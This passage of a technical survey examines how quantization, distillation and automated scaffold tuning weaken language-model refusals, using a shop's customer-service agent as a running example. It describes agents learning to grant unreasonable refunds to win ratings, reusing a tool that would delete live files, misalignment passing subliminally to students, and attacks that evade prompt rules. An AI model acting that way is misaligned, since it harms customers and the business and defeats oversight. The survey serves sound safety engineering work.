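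The repair took 1.2 GPU hours, and Llama-2's conversation score did not fall. The repaired model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 2.8 for the AQLM version and 12.6 for the original. Wee and colleagues object that such a repair needs extra data and leaves the quantizer's objective unchanged.

Q-resafe always labels the original model's response as better than the quantized model's, whatever the two responses say. If the original explains how to make toxic gas and the quantized model declines, training pushes the quantized model toward the explanation. This will rarely matter when the original complies with 0.3 percent of harmful requests, but it makes Q-resafe a poor choice when the original is unsafe.

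*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning and uses the rounding step to restore them. In a safety-trained model, the activations h for harmful and harmless requests lie in different regions, and fine-tuning brings those regions closer together. For each layer of the model as it was before fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues fit a linear score, w·h + b, that is positive on the harmful side of the boundary.

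They then quantize the fine-tuned model, adjusting how the quantizer scales activations and clips weights. For harmless examples, the objective is the usual reconstruction error. For harmful ones it is

λ log(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is now the activation after rounding and λ sets the strength of the term. Leaving λ aside, a harmful request with a score of −2, which the model represents as if it were harmless, adds 2.13 to the loss. At a score of +2, it adds only 0.13. The quantizer therefore moves harmful requests back across the boundary while leaving harmless ones roughly where they were.

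In the main test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 10 percent harmful examples. The fine-tuned model complied with 44.2 percent of harmful requests. Q-realign at 8 bits reduced this to 8.7 percent, while accuracy on a general-knowledge exam fell from 48.3 to 47.8 percent. For Gemma2-9B, compliance fell from 67.1 to 4.0 percent, and accuracy dropped by 2.3 points. Calibration used 150 harmful and 50 harmless examples, and repairing a 7-billion-weight model took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

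The method works less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama-2's compliance was 13.6 percent and its exam accuracy was 45.4 percent. With both at 4 bits, compliance fell to 2.9 percent, but accuracy also fell, to 28.4 percent, and the answers became less coherent. Tan and colleagues call the 2.9 percent compliance rate meaningless.

They did not test over-refusal, which is a particular concern for the shop. A customer's question about which cleaners must never be mixed may produce activations close to those from a request for help making toxic gas, and the objective pushes that whole region toward refusal. The choice of reference system also matters. A compliance rate of 8.7 percent is much better than the fine-tuned Llama-2's, but it would fail a one-point non-inferiority margin against the model before fine-tuning, which complied with none of the harmful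 requests in Tan and colleagues' tests.

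## Safety losses in distillation and attempts to prevent them

A quantized model starts from weights that already produce refusals. In distillation, the student may have to learn the desired refusals from a teacher model, which it can do only if the training conveys them. A student that already refuses harmful requests can also stop refusing them while learning a different task.

### Why a safe teacher can produce an unsafe student

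Suppose the shop distills its large model into a small one on 20,000 past tickets, and the large model declined a harmful request in 20 of them. If the small model answered all 20 and copied the large model everywhere else, the two would still match on 99.9 percent of tickets. The other 19,980 responses are attempts to help, so training makes helpful openings more likely in general. In the earlier novelist example, a small increase in that likelihood changes the answer.

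The refusals a student model copies can be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On some prompts, the first sentence of the model's reasoning determined whether it refused, and opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed gradually. The paper suggests that imitation may reproduce the form of deliberation without its full function, although the two models differ in more than distillation.

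In the theoretical model of *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026), a student's safety after distillation depends on how well it could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and on how differently the teacher treats the two. A more accurate teacher therefore doesn't necessarily make the student safer.

### Losing refusals on harmless tasks

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured how much safety behavior safety-trained student models lose when distilled on harmless data. They distilled Llama from 8 to 3 billion parameters, Gemma from 9 to 2 billion and Qwen from 7 to 3 billion, using Dolly-15k, a set of everyday instructions with reference answers. The training loss gave equal weight to matching those answers and matching the teacher's probabilities.

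They trained each student in two formats. One was the model's chat template, which adds special markers around the user's and the assistant's turns, and the other was plain text. The main tests always used the chat template, as a deployed system would. These are the attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests:

| Student | Test | Before distillation | Plain-text training | Chat-template training |
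|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

The chat template was worse for safety in every row but produced better answers to ordinary instructions. Budathoki and colleagues suspect that a model's refusals depend partly on the template's markers, and that training on thousands of harmless chats weakens the connection between the markers and refusal.

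The teacher may contribute little to the safety loss. Training Gemma on the reference answers without a teacher, using the chat template, raised its SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2 percent, slightly higher than with distillation. Qwen's HarmBench rate rose to 31.9 percent, also slightly higher than with distillation. Only Llama did much worse on HarmBench with a teacher (39.8 percent) than without one (22.5 percent).

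Plain-text training also protects less than it appears to in the table. Without the chat template, the plain-text Gemma student complied with 41.0 percent of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 19.9 percent before distillation. The plain-text Qwen student complied with 57.7 percent, compared with 54.1 percent for the student trained on chats. Some of the damage apparently occurs when requests match the training format, so the shop would have to ensure that every request reaches the model in the chat template.

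Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. Their results seem to me to better fit the explanation that most of the damage occurs when the two formats match. A Llama student on the chat template with a plain-text teacher complied with 13.4 percent of HarmBench requests, less than half the rate when both used plain text. A student may learn less from a teacher in a different format, and the safety scores in that comparison can't rule this out.

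### Training on a teacher's refusals

One apparent remedy is to add refusals to the training data. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three student models on OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts. Most of these responses were refusals. The prompts were in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Arabic, Russian, Bengali and Hindi. The researchers then tested the students on MultiJail in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data.

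On this test, o1-mini had a jailbreak success rate of 3.1 percent. The students had these rates:

| Student | Before | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could be due to chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a small added set gave a similar result, 19.8 percent.

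Zhang and colleagues propose three causes of the safety loss, which may combine. About a third of o1-mini's responses were "boundary" cases, which stay harmless while discussing a dangerous subject, for instance by explaining why one option in a multiple-choice question is unsafe. A student may learn from these to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. Distillation may also amplify the teacher's occasional failures. Finally, narrow training may make the student forget earlier skills, including its safety training.

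The last column of the table supports the explanation based on boundary cases, although removing those cases also left less training data. Forgetting explains less of the safety loss. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 5 to 8 points after training on all the responses, but Llama and Qwen lost about as much when they were trained on simple refusals and became safer. No experiment isolated the effect of amplifying the teacher's failures.

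In Swahili and Javanese, part of Qwen's safety loss came from better language skills, which can also enable a model to write harmful answers. The share of garbled or irrelevant replies fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount.

The two students that became safer may also have become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Their training data contained no ordinary requests with helpful answers, and the tests covered only jailbreaks and mathematics.

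### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up a teacher's trait from training data that appear unrelated to it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) described as "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They used a system prompt to tell a teacher that it loves cats, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any response that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining responses, without the prompt, named cats as its favorite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues also found that students trained on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher became misaligned.

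Their explanation assumes that both models start from the same weights. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ, which includes the trait. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and δ is

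δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's weights, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the models start from different weights, δ is large and the approximation fails.

Weakened refusals can spread in this way too. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals in Qwen2.5-7B by altering its internal activations, until it complied with 92 of 100 harmful requests instead of 4. This teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of Qwen was trained on the answers. The student complied with 60 harmful requests, while a control student trained on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts complied with 6. This difference of 54 is 61 percent of the teacher's increase of 88. In Llama-2-7B, the effect was smaller and appeared mainly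 once the teacher rarely refused. The student complied with 5 percent of requests when its teacher complied with 45 percent, and with 25 percent when its teacher complied with 94 percent.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. It was strongest for matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained every weight. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50 percent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt, close to the original 9 percent. Lawrence Feng replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), tuning the learning rate for each matrix size and adding data. The trait then appeared at every size, and also when all the weights were trained,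 although that took hundreds of thousands of examples.

Whether the teacher and student must share a base model is also in doubt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97 percent of runs, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, this happened in 14 percent of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

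In those runs, students trained only on numbers that the teacher wrote. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Tang and colleagues worked mostly with small models and harmless preferences, so weakened refusals may transfer differently. Still, choosing a teacher from another family reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

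### Why filtering the data is not enough

Filtering the training text does not guarantee that the student will satisfy a safety invariant, which concerns its behavior after training. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to respond harmfully on one kind of task, such as medical advice, and used them for on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text it generates. A filter removed misaligned responses before each update, discarding 15 to 20 percent of the samples. The student still became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

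Misalignment also passed to a student in an experiment whose training text contained nothing for a filter to remove. A Llama student trained on correct reference solutions to mathematics problems while matching a misaligned teacher's probabilities for each token. Its rate of misaligned responses averaged 21.8 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model. The rate reached 71.5 percent when training used more varied harmless prompts and the teacher's own answers. Askin and colleagues conclude that the data control how much misalignment passes to the student, while the teacher determines which tasks it affects most. Training misaligned students on an aligned teacher by the same methods restored them to nearly their original state.

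A student model can pick up a teacher's trait even from text that contradicts it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained students on faithful paraphrases written by a biased teacher. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Gisler, He and Qiu suggest tracking where data come from and testing the model that produced them. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method, STIFLE, that identifies and blocks such transfer without harming task performance, but its demonstrations also use animal preferences. The shop should therefore test the teacher before distillation and the student afterwards, even if every training ticket looks harmless.

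### Distillation methods that protect refusals

One way to protect refusals is to use the original model as a second teacher. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) does this to repair models after harmful fine-tuning. It trains the model toward the probabilities of the original, safety-trained version on harmful prompts, and toward those of the fine-tuned version on task prompts to keep the skill it learned. The shop could adapt this by using the original small model as the teacher for harmful requests and the large model as the teacher for tickets. This would penalize every departure from the student's original refusals, but the share of harmful prompts in training would act like a fixed weight on that penalty and would not cap violations.

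Safety training also needs some ordinary data. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled a safety-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters into a Llama student with 3 billion, adding a separate loss for ordinary instructions. Without that loss, the student's utility score fell from 51.1 to 47.4 percent, and its safety also got worse. The source of the safety data matters too. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training a model on another model's safety responses sometimes improved safety but consistently weakened reasoning, whereas training it on its own responses preserved its reasoning.

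Training can also target only the words that matter for refusing. *EOPSA* (2026) found that safety-related tokens made up 29 percent of the positions where its teacher and student diverged, but 48 percent of the total divergence. Training on all the positions hurt reasoning. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, go further and use only 50 tokens. They create a teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to the model's own activations, which makes it refuse everything, and select the tokens that this change promotes most consistently. The student then trains on 100 harmful prompts with the loss

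Σ π(v) log(π(v)/q(v)), summed over the 50 tokens v

where π is the student's probability and q the teacher's. Over the whole vocabulary, this sum is lowest when the student copies the teacher. Over a few tokens it isn't. If q is 0.99 for a single refusal token, the loss is lowest at π = 0.99/e, or about 0.36, so the formula could even weaken a confident refusal.

In tests, average attack success fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, with no loss in average capability, but only from 3.8 to 3.5 percent for Llama-3-8B. Training on a teacher that refuses everything risks making the student over-refuse. Qwen's score for answering ordinary instructions fell only from 96 to 94 percent, so it did not start refusing requests in general, but this is weak evidence about how it handles borderline requests.

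Over-refusal occurs in practice. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from reasoning teachers leaked private data less often than ordinary instruction-tuned models. In one attack, the distilled models leaked data 49.7 percent of the time, compared with 96.5 percent for the instruction-tuned models. But the distilled models also refused more often in the privacy tests and severely over-refused harmless questions about ethics.

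*RefusalGuard* (2026), a method for fine-tuning in general, protects the internal representations associated with refusal and reports better safety with competitive task performance. The template study shows that safety can decline even when such representations are largely preserved. After plain-text distillation, Llama's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original, where 1 means identical, but the model's HarmBench rate had risen by 17.6 points.

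### Teacher or original student as the reference

The right baseline for judging whether distillation preserved safety is the student before distillation, because its weights are the ones distillation changes. The teacher is an input to the training, like the data.

In the Qwen experiment, the choice of baseline determines whether the distilled student passes a non-inferiority test. The student complied with 60 percent of harmful requests, 32 points less than its teacher's 92 percent, so it passes when compared with the teacher. But the student began as the ordinary Qwen model, which complied with only 4 percent. Compared with that model, the student's harmful compliance was 56 points higher, which exceeds any reasonable margin. The control student complied with 6 percent, which suggests that the altered teacher caused nearly all of the increase and the training itself very little.

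A student model can also pass when compared with its earlier self but fail when compared with its teacher. When Llama was trained only on o1-mini's simple refusals, its jailbreak rate fell from 12.5 to 5.9 percent. With a margin of one percentage point, that is well within the limit based on its earlier self but above the 4.1 percent limit based on o1-mini, whose rate is 3.1 percent. A company that replaced o1-mini with this student would nearly double the rate at which jailbreaks succeed.

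The shop is in that position because its large model is both the teacher and the agent customers use now. Its small model must therefore pass a safety comparison with its own version from before distillation, to show that distillation did not make it less safe, and another with the current agent before replacing it. If the small model had no safety training before distillation, the first comparison would be too easy to pass to mean much, and the decision would depend on the second comparison and any absolute threshold.

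## Tuning agent scaffolds without removing safeguards

Scaffold tuning can make a model refuse less, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested self-improving agents and found large drops in refusals, even when nobody had removed a safeguard.

### How a workflow search lost refusals

In one experiment, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a search method that rewrites prompts and the code connecting model calls. They ran it with Qwen2.5-72B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The original workflow called the model once per problem. After 20 rounds of search, accuracy on the validation problems had risen from 81.6 to 93.3 percent. They then gave the original and optimized workflows the 160 malware requests in the RedCode-Gen test. The refusal rate was 36.3 percent with the original workflow and 5.6 percent with the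 optimized one, while the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

The new workflow asks the model for three separate answers, then uses a further call, the ensemble step, to pick the one that seems most consistent. This can filter out wrong answers on ordinary problems, but it can also favor the most complete malware when the request is for malware. In one example, two of the answers only printed messages in place of part of the malicious behavior, while the third implemented it. The ensemble step chose the third because it followed the description most closely.

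Asking three times also makes a final refusal less likely. If each attempt independently had a 36.3 percent chance of ending in a refusal, and the ensemble step always chose code over a refusal, the final answer would be a refusal 4.8 percent of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6 percent. The match may be a coincidence, because the test used a low temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike, and AFlow can also change the prompts. Shao and colleagues support their explanation with a worked example rather than a run that adds only the ensemble step.

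A code review that looks for deleted safeguards, such as the shop's refund check, would probably have missed this because AFlow's search only added steps.

Shao and colleagues then told the ensemble step to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. Refusals rose from 5.6 to 13.1 percent and attack success fell from 83.1 to 77.5 percent. This recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals and reversed a fifth of the rise in attack success. The instruction comes too late if all three answers already contain malware. Shao and colleagues also call it a patch that people can apply only after finding the weak step, and it is hard to predict which steps a search will add.

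The shop could instead write the rule for combining answers in code, so that the workflow refuses if any of the three attempts is a refusal. Under the same simplified assumptions, it would refuse 74 percent of the malware requests. But if the agent refuses 4 percent of harmless questions on each attempt, the workflow would refuse about 11.5 percent of them, so this fix also needs an over-refusal test.

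### Memory as a second route

Some scaffolds store notes from earlier tasks and insert them into later prompts, which changes the agent's behavior without changing its code. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent of this kind, with the much larger model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 real software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies that had helped. The share of problems it solved rose from 46 to 60 percent. On the malware requests, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The remaining 25 percent of responses were neither refusals nor full successes.

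The memory may not explain the whole drop, because the prompt changed too. The prompt in the first test described the model only as a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt in the second also instructed it to learn from previous successful tasks and use their strategies. A run with the new prompt and an empty memory would have separated the two effects. Adding a reminder that the memories were only for reference raised refusals to 66.9 percent without reducing the share of software problems solved.

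In another experiment, which closely resembles the shop, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and stored the rating that followed each action. Shao and colleagues tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. A test before deployment, or even at round 50, would have shown no problem.

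In a separate test, Gemini-2.5-Pro refunded an order when the customer had only asked about the exchange policy. Its memory listed a 99.5 percent success rate for refunds and 2 percent for explanations of policy. The researchers wrote those records, so the test shows that a capable model may follow skewed records, but it doesn't measure how often real records would become that skewed. Still, the shop should treat a memory update as an optimization step. Shao and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's state, running a safety test before a change goes live, and keeping a tested way to restore an earlier version.

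### Searching for accuracy and safety together

AFlow's score didn't include safety. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, present a search that does include it. As in *Meta-Harness*, a coding agent (here Claude Code) rewrites the scaffold. It tries to maximize

R = accuracy + λₛ × safety − λₜ × tokens

The safety weight λₛ is 1, and the token weight is set so that saving 1,000 tokens counts as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy. For most tasks, the search evaluated about 100 scaffolds on 50 examples and tested the result on 50 others. For the three tasks that measure safety behavior, it evaluated about 25 scaffolds.

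Those three tasks come from U-SafeBench, in which the right response depends on the user. For example, an agent may buy tequila for most adults but should refuse if the user has mentioned having hepatitis. The score is the average of the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests carried out, with half credit for partial responses. An agent therefore scores 0.5 if it either refuses every request or carries out every request.

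MoMHa scored 0.781, averaged over the three tasks and twelve models, compared with 0.569 for an accuracy-only search in the style of *Meta-Harness*. The best of the other methods, a prompt optimizer called TextGrad, scored 0.747. An agent that helps with every request or refuses every request would score 0.5, so 0.569 is a very poor result. MoMHa's 0.781 is hard to interpret without separate scores for harmless and unsafe requests. It could mean that the agent handled 78.1 percent of both kinds correctly, or that it helped with every harmless request and refused only 56.2 percent of the unsafe ones.

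The comparison also doesn't show that an accuracy-only search lowers safety, because on the safety tasks the accuracy-only system ran a hand-prepared scaffold that no search had changed. The gap shows how much a search can gain by optimizing for these tasks directly. Each task also had its own search, so the safety figure comes from scaffolds built for the safety tasks. Mukherjee and Tanjim multiply every other task's accuracy by that same figure in their combined results. A high combined score for coding is therefore no evidence that the coding scaffold would refuse to write malware, the behavior that AFlow's workflow lost.

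The search adds two protections against the code it generates. Before a candidate runs, a program parses its code and rejects the candidate if it imports modules for running commands or using the network, or calls functions on a banned list. Accepted candidates run in a sandbox, an isolated environment limited here to 30 seconds per call, 200 API calls, 100,000 tokens and five minutes in total. These checks protect the computer that runs the search. A workflow like AFlow's, with three model calls and a choice between the answers, could pass them all.

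The reward is a weighted score, so it sets no minimum for safety, and saving tokens can outweigh a loss of safety. For example, removing a safety check that uses 1,500 tokens gains 1.5 points, which more than offsets a one-point loss of safety.

A candidate must pass the code checks, a trial run with a simulated model and a short screening test, reach a minimum value of R, and then improve on the best R so far. None of these conditions sets a separate minimum for safety behavior. The shop could add one by rejecting any scaffold whose safety score falls too far below the original's. But with 50 examples, a single response can move the score by about two points, so whether a scaffold stayed within a narrow margin would depend mostly on chance.

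### Searching the safety layer itself

MoMHa treats safety as one goal for the whole scaffold. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) keep the model fixed and search only for the layer that protects the agent. Each candidate layer consists of a written policy and a program. The policy is for the agent's model and any models that check its work. The program controls what each model sees, when a check runs, what the system stores between steps, and whether a tool call goes ahead.

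A model called the Designer writes a candidate layer from a description of the application and records of earlier failures. A second model, the Criticizer, looks for rules that only fit the test cases, such as a rule that blocks one particular file name. It has no access to the test cases, and checks whether an attacker could evade each rule by renaming a file or rewording a request. Candidates that pass go through progressively larger tests, which measure usefulness and attack success separately so that a layer can't score well by blocking everything.

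Li and colleagues ran 15 searches, one for each combination of a model and an application (file management, finance or telecom customer service). On held-out tasks, attack success fell from 50.9 to 12.6 percent when the user asked for something harmful, and from 40.4 to 7.4 percent when an attacker hid instructions in content that the agent read. The agents completed 79.8 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 83.1 percent. With Progent, a defense designed by experts, attack success rates were similar, but agents completed only 56.4 percent of ordinary tasks. The comparison favors the search because it tuned a new layer for every combination, while each expert design stayed the same.

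The telecom results are the most relevant to the shop. Two other fixed defenses, CaMeL and DRIFT, didn't help there at all, because the harmful actions used ordinary customer-service tools. A defense that looks for unusual tools or suspicious text will miss a fraudulent refund, which uses the same tool as a legitimate one. In finance, the searched layer kept a history of transactions because trades that are each permissible can add up to market manipulation.

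The right layer also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only a light policy and two checks that judge meaning to reach zero attack success on held-out tasks, while the less safe GLM-5 needed more fixed rules in code. If the shop later quantizes its model or replaces it with a distilled one, the existing layer may be too weak, so the shop would have to test it again with the new model.

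EvoSafeHarness returns the candidate with the best combination of low attack success and high usefulness, so it doesn't guarantee a particular level of safety. The Designer can also rewrite the enforcement program in every round. However, developers can mark some components as fixed, and EvoSafeHarness rejects any candidate that modifies them. Rules that must never change belong in these fixed components or outside the search.

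### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

Li and colleagues point out that an attack on the model can defeat a rule in the prompt, because the rule depends on that same model to interpret and follow it. The reminders that Shao and colleagues added are rules of this kind, and they recovered only part of the lost safety.

A rule enforced in code works even if the model ignores its instructions, but only if the optimizer can't change that code. The shop should therefore move its refund check from the scaffold into the refund service, which runs separately and holds the only password to the payment system. The optimizer can then rewrite every line of the scaffold without enabling unapproved refunds.

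Moving the check doesn't remove the incentive to avoid it, because runs that need approval still fail in the test environment. The search will therefore favor scaffolds that never request approval, and might find one that offers everyone $199. Adding a simulated employee who approves valid requests and rejects others would let scaffolds score well by using the approval process properly.

Code can enforce a requirement on every run when the requirement depends on facts that a program can look up. The table applies this to the shop.

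| Requirement | What code can check | What code can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves large refunds | The amount, the customer's recent total and the approval record | Whether the employee should have approved |
| The customer gives identification first | Whether the order number and postcode match | Whether the person typing them is the customer |
| The agent stays within its budget | Tokens, tool calls and money used so far | Whether the spending was worthwhile |
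| The agent touches only its own files | Which files and network addresses it may use | Whether a permitted change does harm |
| The agent doesn't explain how to make toxic gas | Whether a judge model ran, and whether the system blocked what it flagged | Whether the judge was right |

The recent total in the first row fixes the earlier problem of a $900 payment split into six $150 refunds. The check only needs to store past refunds, as the searched finance layer stored past trades.

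File permissions can prevent serious damage without any judgment about intent. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent built a tool that makes two folders identical. When a user later asked it to update one database settings file, it reused that tool, which would have deleted every other settings file in the live system. Nobody meant any harm, and limiting the agent's write access to that one file would have prevented the deletion. In their tests across eight models and 25 pairs of programming tasks, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. They recommend running all agent code in a sandbox with strict limits on computing resources, network and files, and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions.

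None of this would have prevented the loss in the AFlow experiment, where the harm was in the text of the answer, which a user could copy and run on another computer. A sandbox limits only what the agent's own code can do, and a spending limit hardly affects a short malicious program. Recognizing a request for such a program requires judging its meaning, which in practice takes a model. Code can ensure that a judge model examines every answer and that the agent can't override its verdict. The verdict can still be wrong, so the shop has to measure the judge's error rate like any other behavior.

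### What standing invariants can guarantee

Rules in code also have to survive later releases, when both people and optimizers may change the system. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) proposes a fixed set of invariants that every release must satisfy, and requires developers to write the acceptance tests for a new feature before the feature itself. Soni applied the method to Antahkarana, an open system for running agents.

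Its central rule extends the idea of the refund check to every action. A component called the control ring decides whether to allow each proposed action. For each action it allows, it issues a capability token, a signed pass that works once and only for that action. Tools that affect the outside world won't run without one.

The system may adopt a stricter version of its own policy automatically once that version passes its tests, but a person must approve a looser one. In one run, the system made its policy stricter by lowering the risk score at which it notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59. The component that proposes changes can write only policy rules, so it cannot edit the tests used to evaluate its proposals. However, because only loosening requires approval, the policy could drift toward over-refusal, so the tests need to limit that too.

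Soni checked part of this design exhaustively, using a small model of how the control ring, the tokens, the tools and a supervisor interact. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible transition, and repeats this from each new state until no more appear. It found 291 states. Three rules held in all of them:

- No tool acts without a valid token for that action.
- An agent does nothing in any later step after a supervisor has paused or stopped it.
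- No token works twice.

Soni then deliberately broke the model, once for each rule. The checker found all three faults and returned the shortest sequence leading to each, between four and eight steps long. This test is a useful precaution because a checker with a bug might approve everything.

Soni lists six invariants beside the 291 states in the summary of results, but names only these three when describing the check. At least one of the six standing invariants, that developers write tests before code, describes how people work, so it can't be true or false in a model of tokens and tools.

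The model also leaves out the learned component that scores how risky an action is. If that component scores a fraudulent refund as routine, the control ring issues a valid token and the tool pays it, yet all three rules still hold. The check therefore shows that no action in the small model bypasses the decision, but not whether the decision is right.

The running software could also differ from the model. To detect this, Soni replays records of the system's actions through the model, and a release fails if any record is inconsistent with the model. A million synthetic records of legal behavior passed, and a handmade record of a bypass failed, as it should. Monitors also check a sample of events in the live system. Soni acknowledges that these measures reduce the gap between model and code but do not eliminate it.

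Soni reports that the original invariants held without modification over six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests. Rerunning the checker adds little support for that claim, because checking an unchanged model always produces the same result. The evidence about the newer software comes mainly from the replayed records and the tests, and Soni describes the results as self-graded. In one of those tests, the system blocked all 432 attacks that tried to make it act on injected instructions. If those attacks were a random sample of the ones it will face, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.7 percent, and attackers who know the system would not choose at random. Soni plans an open challenge for outside attackers, but it was not complete when the paper came out.

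## Regression test suites as acceptance gates

Code can block an unapproved refund, but it can't guarantee that the model will refuse when it should, so the shop has to test each new version. A regression suite is a set of tests that the shop keeps and reruns after every change, and a gate is the rule for accepting or rejecting the new version based on the results. The gate doesn't depend on how the version was made, so the shop can use the same suite to test a compiled prompt, a distilled or quantized model, or a rewritten scaffold.

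### What goes into a safety suite

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes a test suite for an assistant in clinical research software. Its core is a frozen set of cases that cover the main uses and past failures. The suite runs again whenever the model, the prompts, the document search or the documents change. Each answer must still meet its constraints, such as refusing a request, but the wording can differ. Red-teamers, who attack the system to find weaknesses, turn each new attack they discover into a permanent test.

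The shop's suite might have these parts:

| Part | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Past failures | The exact wording that once got the agent to name a toxic mixture | Any help with the mixture |
| Prohibited behaviors | Requests for toxic gas recipes, some presented as fiction | Any help with the recipe |
| Matched harmless requests | "Which cleaners must I never mix?" | A refusal |
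| Agent runs | A simulated customer demands $900 back | A refund in the action record without prior approval |
| Fresh cases | New attacks and a random sample of last week's conversations | Any of the failures above |

The harmless requests share the subject and vocabulary of the harmful ones, so a version can't pass by refusing every message that mentions bleach. To test privacy, Zhou suggests planting invented personal data. The shop could add a fake customer to its test database and have a program flag any reply that contains her address.

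Abbas and colleagues want every update tested on both a persistent set and a fresh one. The persistent set makes results comparable over time, while the fresh set shows how the system handles requests it wasn't tuned on. They also warn that counting outcomes such as "answered" or "refused" misses changes within an answer. For example, a reply about which cleaners must never be mixed would still count as "answered" if it began to include quantities.

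Each part of a regression suite needs its own pass threshold so that a gain in one doesn't hide a loss in another. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose separate thresholds for each category of risk, though they acknowledge choosing the values by intuition. In their small trial with 25 coding prompts and several Claude models, login functions stayed stable between versions, while tasks with strict output formats often broke. One database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, under the same model name. The provider may have changed something, or the difference may be random variation, which is hard to rule out because each prompt ran only three to five times.

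### What a clean result proves

If a new version has a true failure rate of p and the test runs are independent, it passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. When it does pass them all, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/n. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs in total if one fails.

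*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to public benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 requests, so a clean result shows only that the failure rate is below 0.57 percent. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still pass all 520 about 59 percent of the time. Kaur argues that such benchmarks are still useful, because 299 clean runs are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent.

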